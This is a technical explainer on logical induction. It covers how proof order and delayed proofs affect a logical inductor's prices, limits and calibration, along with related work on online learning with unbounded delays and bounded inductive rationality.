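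Averaging the prices of two logical inductors to reduce the effect of order may not produce a logical inductor, even if both use the same process. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* proves this with a list of sentences that refer to an inductor's own prices. The first inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches 50 cents. The second has to resist more powerful traders, which have time to calculate whether each sentence is true, so its price approaches $1 for true sentences and $0 for false ones. The average is therefore close to 75 cents for true sentences and 25 cents for false ones. A trader can tell from these prices which sentences are true, buy those at 75 cents, sell the false ones at 25 cents, and make about 25 cents on each. The average therefore fails the logical induction criterion, although it still has a coherent limit.

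### A logical inductor whose limit ignores the order

We can also build a logical inductor whose limit doesn't depend on the proof order. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that we can get an inductor for PA by starting with an inductor over an empty theory and conditioning it on PA's axioms. The same method works with the theorems from any deductive process.

Run LIA with a process that never lists anything, and call its prices Qₙ. On day n, spend n steps of computation on the deductive process for PA and join the theorems found so far with "and" to make one sentence, Tₙ. The new price of φ is

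Qₙ(φ and Tₙ) / Qₙ(Tₙ).

If the early prices make this ratio greater than 1, or if the denominator is zero, the price is 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the resulting prices form a logical inductor over PA.

They don't discuss whether its limit depends on the order, but their other theorems settle the question. As n grows, the limiting probability Q∞(Tₙ) can only fall, and uniform non-dogmatism stops it from falling to zero. The limiting probability of "φ and Tₙ" also falls towards some value. Another of their theorems, affine coherence, implies that the prices on day n approach the same two values. The new price of φ therefore approaches

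Q∞(φ and every theorem of PA) / Q∞(every theorem of PA).

For example, if the numerator is 0.005 and the denominator is 0.02, the probability of φ ends up at 25%. Rearranging the theorems changes neither number, so every complete process leads to the same limit, as with Eisenstat's prior.

This method conditions on the truth of theorems, as the trollable reasoners do, but it works because Qₙ also changes from day to day. A trollable reasoner starts from one fixed distribution that a program can calculate, and any such distribution has to give probability zero to all the theorems of PA being true together. Q∞ can give them a positive probability because no program can calculate it.

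According to *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, we can speed up a logical inductor and its deductive process together by keeping only the days numbered 2^(2ⁿ). The new third day is the old day 256, and the new fifth day is the old day 4,294,967,296. The sped-up inductor is a logical inductor over the faster process, and even traders that run in exponential time can't exploit it. It has the same limit as the original because its prices are a subsequence of the original's, which converge. But this doesn't show that LIA would reach the same limit if we ran it from scratch on the faster process.

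### Why the criterion depends on the process

The logical induction criterion is defined relative to a particular deductive process, so the same prices can satisfy it for one process and violate it for another that proves the same theorems slightly later.

Let φₖ be the false equation "k + k = 2k + 1". Suppose a fast process refutes φₖ on day k and a slow one refutes it on day k + 1. Take a logical inductor over the fast process that prices every refuted sentence at exactly zero. (LIA needs only a small change to do this. MarketMaker can fix those prices first and then search for the others, because a share that is worthless in every plausible world can't make anyone money at a price of zero.)

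On each day k, a trader gets k shares of φₖ for free. Relative to the fast process, these shares are already worthless. Relative to the slow process, φₖ is still true in some plausible world on day k, so the shares count as worth k dollars until the next day. Because the trader pays nothing and its plausible net worth has no upper limit, it exploits these prices relative to the slow process, even though each day's gain disappears the next day.

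The argument needs infinitely many sentences, because if the slow process were late with only one refutation, a trader that took one share a day would have a limited number of shares when the refutation arrived. It also needs prices that are zero or fall towards zero fast enough. A logical inductor over the slow process will learn that the φₖ are false, and its price for φₖ on day k will approach zero before the refutation arrives. But those prices must fall slowly enough that buying k shares of φₖ on each day k would have an infinite total cost, or the same trader would exploit them.

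*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proves that a trader could exploit a reasoner that skipped to the final beliefs P∞ of a logical inductor and used them as its prices every day. P∞ isn't computable, so these prices wouldn't be a market in the usual sense, but the definition of exploitation still applies to them.

The proof uses a branching tree of undecidable sentences. Level m has 2ᵐ sentences, exactly one of which must be true, and it could be any of them. Their prices add up to $1, so the cheapest costs at most 2⁻ᵐ dollars. A trader works through the whole tree, holding $1 worth of one sentence at a time and selling it before buying the next. The prices never change, so the trader gets its dollar back each time and can never lose more than $1. When it reaches the cheapest sentence at level 20, its dollar buys at least 1,048,576 shares. These would be worth over a million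 dollars if the sentence were true, and no theorem rules that out. The possible value grows without limit at deeper levels.

The post's original tree used statements about consistency, some of which contradict each other. A commenter showed how to repair it with self-referential sentences.

The post suggests two ways to relax the definition of exploitation. One is to count unlimited gains only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. The other is to require the trader's wealth to grow towards infinity in some world, rather than peak briefly and fall back. The commenter sketched an argument that constant prices would fail even under the second version. A trader could look for sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on such that the conjunction of the first n has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, and spend 2⁻ⁿ dollars on that conjunction for each n. It would spend at most $1 in total and get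 at least one share of each conjunction, so its wealth would grow towards infinity if all the sentences were true.

A relaxed criterion called "weak logical induction" allows constant prices. Sam Eisenstat did most of the work on a proof that the two criteria are closer than this suggests, which was unpublished when last discussed. As informally described, the proof shows that any method that sets prices from the theorems seen so far, and meets the weak criterion for every deductive process, also meets the original criterion for every process. The full result may need further technical assumptions. If the result holds, constant prices satisfy the weak criterion only when someone has chosen them in advance for a particular process. A method that has to work with every process can't start with the final prices, because the theorems available on the first day don't determine which ones will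 follow.

### Theorems that never arrive

A process that withholds a theorem forever is no longer complete for PA, and a logical inductor then treats the theorem as undecidable.

Suppose x is "1+1=2", and a troll announces "if x, then t" for every theorem t of PA but never announces x or any t on its own. All these announcements are true in any world where x is false, so such worlds always stay plausible. Non-dogmatism then requires the price of x to settle strictly between 0 and 1. The price might stay near 0.6 forever, although x is a theorem. We can still recover the rest of arithmetic by conditioning the inductor on x, which gives a logical inductor over PA.

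A delay in announcing x, however long, would still leave the limit of its price at $1. Until x is announced, LIA's prices are the same whether x is delayed or withheld forever, so nobody can tell the two cases apart by watching them. Withholding a theorem also has no effect on its final price if the other announcements imply it by Boolean algebra.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) criticises logical induction for being "theory-dependent" in this way. The theory comes from outside, and nothing in the framework explains why anyone should believe PA rather than some other theory. The paper favours an approach in which theories earn belief by making money on the market. Starting from an empty theory answers only part of this objection. The inductor would end up giving positive probability to PA, but also to every other consistent theory whose axioms a program can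 list, including PA plus the false claim that PA is inconsistent.

### Two programs for the same process

The description of a deductive process can also matter, even if it doesn't affect which theorems the process lists or when. LIA's prices depend only on the process's output, so two programs with the same output lead to the same prices. But the inductor also has beliefs about the limits of its own prices, and those depend on what PA can prove about the program.

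In *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, Garrabrant (2016) asked for a logical inductor over PA with two properties. PA should prove that every price converges, and the inductor's expectation of the limiting price of φ should approach its current price for φ. The second property is natural to want from a reasoner that trusts its own final judgement.

We can easily modify LIA so that PA can prove the limits exist. We add an instruction that sets all prices to zero forever if the deductive process ever contradicts itself. PA is consistent, so the instruction never takes effect and the prices are the same as without it. PA's proof has two cases. If PA is consistent, the usual convergence proof applies, and if it isn't, every limit is zero.

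The second property fails under the same instruction. PA can't prove that it is consistent, so the inductor can't rule out that its prices will all go to zero. If the inductor ends up giving "PA is consistent" a probability of 80%, its expectation for the final price of "1+1=2" will approach 80 cents, while the actual price approaches $1.

A commenter suggested changing the instruction so that if the process contradicts itself, it stops listing PA's theorems and adds other sentences that don't conflict with the earlier ones. PA could then prove that the process never becomes inconsistent, again without any change to what it actually lists. The commenter offered a proof that the resulting inductor would trust its limits, but later marked one step as false and said the construction seemed broken.

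## What do late and badly ordered proofs cost before the limit?

A logical inductor's final price for a theorem is always $1, but anyone who relies on its prices has to use today's, and the proof may be a million days away. Garrabrant and colleagues prove several results about prices before the limit. Most of these results concern lists of sentences and compare the price of the nth sentence on day n with the truth or with that sentence's later prices.

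### Believing theorems before the proofs arrive

The very slow program from earlier always outputs 0, 1 or 2. Let φₙ be the claim that it does so on input n. We can write φₙ down quickly because we don't have to run the program to do it. Each φₙ is a theorem, since a complete run on input n proves it, but the run for φ₁₀₀ might take 10¹⁰⁰ days.

The *provability induction* theorem covers lists like this. If an efficient program can produce the list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … and every sentence on it is a theorem, the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows. If every sentence is refutable, the price approaches $0. This holds no matter how long the proofs take. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the program to the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof, and the inductor to his more rigorous colleague G. H. Hardy. After checking enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy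 could trust the next one before he had checked it.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose the price of φₙ on day n fell below 90 cents for infinitely many n. A trader could wait for such a day, buy one share, hold it until the process proved the sentence, and then repeat. Each share would earn more than 10 cents. Since the trader would hold at most one unproved share at a time, it would never risk more than 90 cents, and it would exploit the market.

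The trader has to detect when a sentence it has bought is proved, but running the deductive process may take longer than the trader's time limit allows. Its program therefore contains a copy of the process and runs it for only a limited number of steps each day to check those sentences. If a check doesn't finish, the trader treats the sentence as unproved. It may detect a proof years late, but it detects every proof eventually and never mistakes an unproved sentence for a proved one.

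Suppose the process proves φₙ on day 10ⁿ. A trader that buys φ₁ on day 1 can't buy again until day 10. If it then buys φ₁₀, it has to wait until day 10,000,000,000, and a share bought on that day ties up its money until a day whose number has ten billion and one digits. By then it has earned a little over 30 cents. If the trader keeps earning this way forever, that still counts as exploitation, so the theorem holds even under this proof order.

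Checking the nth sentence on day n is only a convention. The sentences φ₂, φ₄, φ₆, … also form an efficient list of theorems, as do φ₃, φ₅, φ₇, …, so the inductor eventually learns at least two sentences a day. The same argument works for a list whose nth member is sentence number n² or sentence number 10n³ + 3.

A related theorem, *persistence of knowledge*, implies that for a list of theorems, the lowest price of φₙ from day n onwards also approaches $1 as n grows. So whatever a troll announces, only finitely many of the φₙ can fall below 99 cents on or after day n, a guarantee that a trollable Bayesian reasoner lacks.

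Provability induction doesn't cover the claim that the slow program outputs 0 on input n, because the claim may be true for some inputs and false for others. But for large n, the prices of the three claims "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" must add up to nearly $1 on day n. Otherwise a trader could exploit the gap, much as in the proof that the limit is coherent. So although an inductor might price both "the output on input 7 is 0" and "the output on input 7 is 1" at $1 on day 7, it can't keep making this mistake with new inputs.

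### What a troll can't do to a whole list

*Preemptive learning* applies to any list of sentences that an efficient program can produce, even if some are true, some are false and some are undecidable. If, for every large n, the price of φₙ reaches 80 cents at some point on or after day n, then the price on day n itself must eventually stay above 79 cents, or any other level below 80. Otherwise a trader could keep buying φₙ cheaply on day n and selling it when its price rose, without needing any proofs.

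In symbols, the theorem is

lim inf Pₙ(φₙ) = lim inf (highest price of φₙ on any day from n onwards).

The lower limit, written "lim inf", is the lowest level that a sequence keeps returning to, or close to. The theorem also covers falling prices. If the price of every φₙ drops to 20 cents or less on day n or later, then the price of φₙ on day n must eventually stay below 21 cents as n grows.

Together, the two halves prevent a troll from pushing every φₙ both up to 80 cents and down to 20 at some point after day n. The first half would require the price of φₙ on day n to end up near 80 cents or higher as n grows, while the second would require it to end up near 20 cents or lower. Both can't be true, so the troll must fail for infinitely many sentences. The "no expected net update" theorem already ruled out such swings on a fixed timetable, but preemptive learning rules them out even if nobody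 can predict their dates or directions.

The troll might still be able to swing infinitely many sentences if no efficient program can pick them out in order. If one could, the same argument would apply to the list of those sentences.

### A good forecaster with a terrible record

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims it considers 70% likely turn out to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues use a list of clustered sentences to show that late answers make good calibration hard to achieve and even hard to measure.

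The first cluster has one sentence, and the next ones have 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All sentences in cluster k make the same claim, that the digit of π at position Ack(k, k) is even, where Ack is the Ackermann function. On the usual definition, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, but the fourth is far too large to write out. A reasoner who can't predict such digits should give every sentence in the later clusters a probability of 50%.

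Suppose the first five clusters are true, false, true, false and true, and the reasoner gives every sentence a probability of 50%. The error on each sentence is its probability minus its truth value, which is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

| Sentences so far | Latest cluster | Share of all sentences that are true | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 100% | −0.50 |
| 11 | false | 9% | +0.41 |
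| 111 | true | 91% | −0.41 |
| 1,111 | false | 9% | +0.41 |
| 11,111 | true | 91% | −0.41 |

The reasoner looks far too cautious after 111 sentences and far too confident after 1,111. Its average error is zero only momentarily, after 2, 20, 202 and 2,020 sentences. Other outcomes would be no better. Each cluster, once complete, makes up more than nine tenths of all the sentences so far, so the share of true sentences at that point is above 90% or below 10%. If the digits keep coming out both even and odd, the share swings between these extremes forever, even though 50% was the right probability every time.

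A theorem called *recurring unbiasedness* still holds for any efficient list of sentences that the theory either proves or refutes. A logical inductor's average error on the list keeps returning to zero, or arbitrarily close to it, and if the average converges, it converges to zero. In the clusters example, this allows the error to swing between −0.41 and +0.41 forever.

The theorem also covers averages over part of a list. A program can give each sentence a weight between 0 and 1, using a continuous formula in the prices, as long as the weights add up to infinity. For instance, the program could give weight only to sentences priced between 70 and 80 cents on their own days. If the share of those that are true converges, its limit must be between 70% and 80%.

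### When do answers arrive in time?

A second theorem, *unbiasedness from feedback*, guarantees that the average error converges to zero. To use it, we have to choose sentences far enough apart for a program to work out each answer before the next prediction. The theorem expresses the spacing with a *deferral function*, a function f with two properties:

- f(n) is always later than n.
- A program can calculate f(n) in time polynomial in f(n).

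The second property lets a program recognise the chosen day when it arrives. The functions n + 1, 2n and 10ⁿ all qualify.

Suppose f is strictly increasing, and we give weight only to sentences numbered f(1), f(2), f(3), .... Suppose also that a program can decide, in a number of steps at most proportional to f(n+1), whether sentence number f(n) is a theorem. Then the average error over the chosen sentences converges to zero.

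This works for the clusters if we choose at most one sentence from each and leave long enough gaps. But after choosing a sentence from the fourth cluster, we would have to wait until a program could calculate digit number Ack(4, 4) of π. With known methods, the number of that day would also be far too large to write out. The average error over the chosen sentences still converges to zero, but those sentences are extremely far apart.

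The "feedback" condition concerns only how hard the sentences are to decide, by any method. Despite the name, it doesn't require the deductive process to reveal each answer in time. A troll therefore can't take the guarantee away by holding the proofs back, as long as the process is complete.

Provability induction helps to explain why. By day f(n+1), an efficient program can determine whether sentence number f(n) is true, so it can list each true sentence and the negation of each false one. This is an efficient list of theorems, so by then the inductor's own prices for those sentences are close to correct and indicate which are true, even if the process won't list any of them for another million days.

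The other calibration results don't depend on the pace of the process either. Recurring unbiasedness requires only that the process eventually settles each sentence. A third result covers lists that look random to the traders. Suppose the nth claim on a list is that digit number Ack(n, n) of π is a 7. If no permitted weighting can pick out part of the list where the long-run share of true claims differs from 10%, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 10 cents. This condition concerns the digits, and it is an assumption, since nobody has proved that they are so hard to predict.

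The clusters fail this test for randomness because the overall share of true sentences never settles. A weaker test uses only "patient" weightings, whose total weight between day n and day f(n) stays below some constant, for a suitable deferral function f. A patient weighting can't count the same digit a billion times before anyone has had time to calculate it. If the clusters pass this weaker test, as they should if the digits are unpredictable, the inductor's price for their nth sentence approaches the right probability, 50 cents, on day n, even though its record keeps swinging.

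### Learning when the answers come later and later

The idea of judging predictions at widely spaced times comes from an earlier paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016). They study a learner that predicts one outcome after another with advice from a pool of forecasters. The learner sees the outcomes only later, and the delays may grow without limit. They were motivated by the case of a learner that watches small computations finish and has to predict much larger ones. They mostly study outcomes generated at random, so that the correct probabilities are well defined.

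Their main obstacle is a random version of the clusters. Somebody tosses a fair coin and uses the result once, tosses another and uses it ten times, then tosses a third and uses it a hundred times. The learner must make all its predictions about a coin before it sees how the coin landed, so the best prediction is always 50%. They score predictions by squared error, so predicting 50% gives a loss of 1/4 each time, while a gambler who always predicts heads with certainty has a loss of 0 for heads and 1 for tails.

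After four coins, the learner has made 1,111 predictions, and the cautious forecaster has lost about 278 points. The gambler has lost at most 111 if the fourth coin landed heads, and at least 1,000 if it landed tails. A learner that trusts whichever forecaster has the best total score would therefore keep switching to and from the gambler, even though the gambler gets no better at predicting coins.

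Researchers often measure a learner by its *regret*, the difference between its total loss and that of the best forecaster in the pool. A learner is *consistent* if its average regret per prediction goes to zero. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor prove that no learner can be consistent here if the pool includes one gambler who always predicts heads and another who always predicts tails. When a coin lands heads, any learner that gave heads 50% or less has far more loss than the first gambler. The same is true of tails and the second gambler. To avoid this, the learner would have to give the correct side more than 50% on every coin, and with fair coins it will almost certainly fail to do so infinitely often. After each failure, its average regret over all predictions so far is at least 0.15 points.

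Giving later predictions less weight fixes this example, because each coin can then count about equally. But the same weights fail if coin k is used 10^(10ᵏ) times. The right weights depend on the delays, which the learner may not know in advance.

The EvOp algorithm compares two forecasters only on predictions where they disagree. After counting one such prediction, it skips the ones that follow until it learns the outcome, so each coin in the example counts at most once. After 100 coins, the cautious forecaster has lost 25 points and each gambler about 50. EvOp takes each forecaster's worst score against any rival, applies a small penalty to forecasters later in the list, and follows the one with the best result. If the pool contains a forecaster that makes the best possible predictions on some part of the sequence, EvOp's predictions on that part converge to the same values.

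EvOp needs an ideal forecaster in the pool, because the proof doesn't guarantee that EvOp will find one that is merely good. There is also no reason to expect EvOp's probabilities for a statement and its negation to add up to 1, as a logical inductor's do in the limit.

In this setting, the learner depends on the source of its answers, so a slower source delays learning. For a finite pool of forecasters that keep disagreeing, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor prove a bound on the wait, though they say that calling their bounds weak "is an understatement". The bound combines the delay before an answer with the time until the forecasters next disagree, and repeats this combined delay many times. If each round takes the learner from day n to day 2n, five rounds that start on day 1 end on day 32. If each round instead goes from day n to day 2ⁿ, they end on day 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits.

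### How a bad order lengthens the wait

None of the results about logical inductors specifies the day when good behaviour starts. "In a timely manner" means that for any margin, there is a day N after which the price of φₙ on day n stays within that margin of the right value, but the definition puts no limit on N.

No program can calculate, for every theorem, how long its price will take to settle. The same is true for efficient lists of theorems, because a list that repeats a single sentence φ forever is efficient. If a program could take any efficient list and calculate a day by which its prices settle, correctly whenever the list contains only theorems, it could do the same for any single theorem. This doesn't rule out a useful bound for a particular list.

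LIA's definition doesn't fix its running time, which depends on the order in which LIA lists traders and tries prices. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how much an inductor computes each day and how fast its prices converge, but they leave the details open.

The ceilings on what traders can earn from LIA show how the pace of proofs matters. The figures below follow from those ceilings but aren't among the published theorems. Suppose a trader buys nothing when φₙ costs 91 cents or more on day n. At 90 cents or less, it buys as much as it can without holding more than one unproved share in total. It earns at least 9 cents on each share. If this trader is tenth on LIA's list and has a budget of $1, it can never be worth more than $6,144, so it can buy only about 68,000 shares in total.

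Suppose the process proves each φₙ a day after the trader buys it, and the trader detects the proof at once. The trader can then buy again every day, so φₙ can cost 90 cents or less on its own day at most about 68,000 times. If each proof takes 1,000 days instead, the trader's money is unavailable for that long after each purchase, and that maximum rises to about 68 million.

If the delays grow, so that the process proves φₙ on day 2ⁿ, the trader can still buy only about 68,000 shares. But five consecutive waits can last until a day whose number has 19,729 digits, and the market may underprice theorems during every wait. The theorem still holds for this proof order, but it gives no protection at any realistic date.

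A better trader might do much more by selling when the price recovered instead of waiting for the proof, or by spreading its money over many theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that they chose their traders to make the proofs simple, and that cleverer ones would exploit mispriced theorems faster. So these figures are limits on the damage based on one strategy, not predictions of how badly LIA would do. Like the bound on swings, they also cover how many mistakes there are but not when they happen.

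### Is a guarantee without a date worth anything?

All these theorems allow absurd prices for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the related criticism that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for particular tasks, and no upper bounds on what a reasoner with limited resources can do. It suggests that improving the theory in both respects would help to build one that could predict the behaviour of real systems.

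Garrabrant and colleagues concede much of this in their paper, writing that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". They say they never intended the algorithm for practical use, and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which predicts a sequence by combining every computable hypothesis about it, with more weight on simpler ones. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but practical machine learning methods also combine many predictors and give more weight to the accurate ones. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction will inspire similar methods for logical uncertainty.

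They also suggest an experiment that would take a narrow subject and a small collection of fast traders, use a standard numerical method to find prices at which the traders roughly agree, and test whether those prices come to reflect logical patterns. Success would show that the approach can be useful even without a proof of how quickly it works, but it wouldn't supply the missing bounds for LIA.

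The comparison with Solomonoff is helpful but slightly inexact. His method predicts as well as any computable predictor, up to a constant amount of error, but in his setting each outcome arrives before the next prediction, so a bad hypothesis soon loses influence. The coin example shows that when delays are unbounded, even an ideal forecaster can look worse than a gambler for most of its history. The lack of useful dates therefore comes partly from the problem itself, not only from a weakness in LIA.

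### Testing promises instead of waiting for proofs

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) later applied similar ideas to decisions by agents that can't work out every logical consequence of what they know. Standard theories of rational choice assume that agents can, which leads to contradictions if an agent's environment contains a description of the agent. This often happens in games, where each player tries to predict the others.

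Their theory replaces traders that bet on sentences with hypotheses that promise rewards. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that keep their promises of high rewards. For example, a hypothesis might recommend an option and promise a payoff of 8. If the agent keeps getting 3 from that option, it has a reason to stop following the hypothesis, even if it never proves anything about why the promise failed.

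Oesterheld and colleagues also study how several such agents interact. They prove a "folk theorem" that describes the strategies these agents can converge to. The name comes from a family of results in game theory about the outcomes that repeated interaction can sustain.

Both theories evaluate advice by its results, and neither sets deadlines. An agent that must test each hypothesis "infinitely often" can still put off its first test of a good hypothesis for a million decisions. But the agent tests hypotheses against the rewards it receives, so it doesn't have to wait for a deductive process to prove a hypothesis right.
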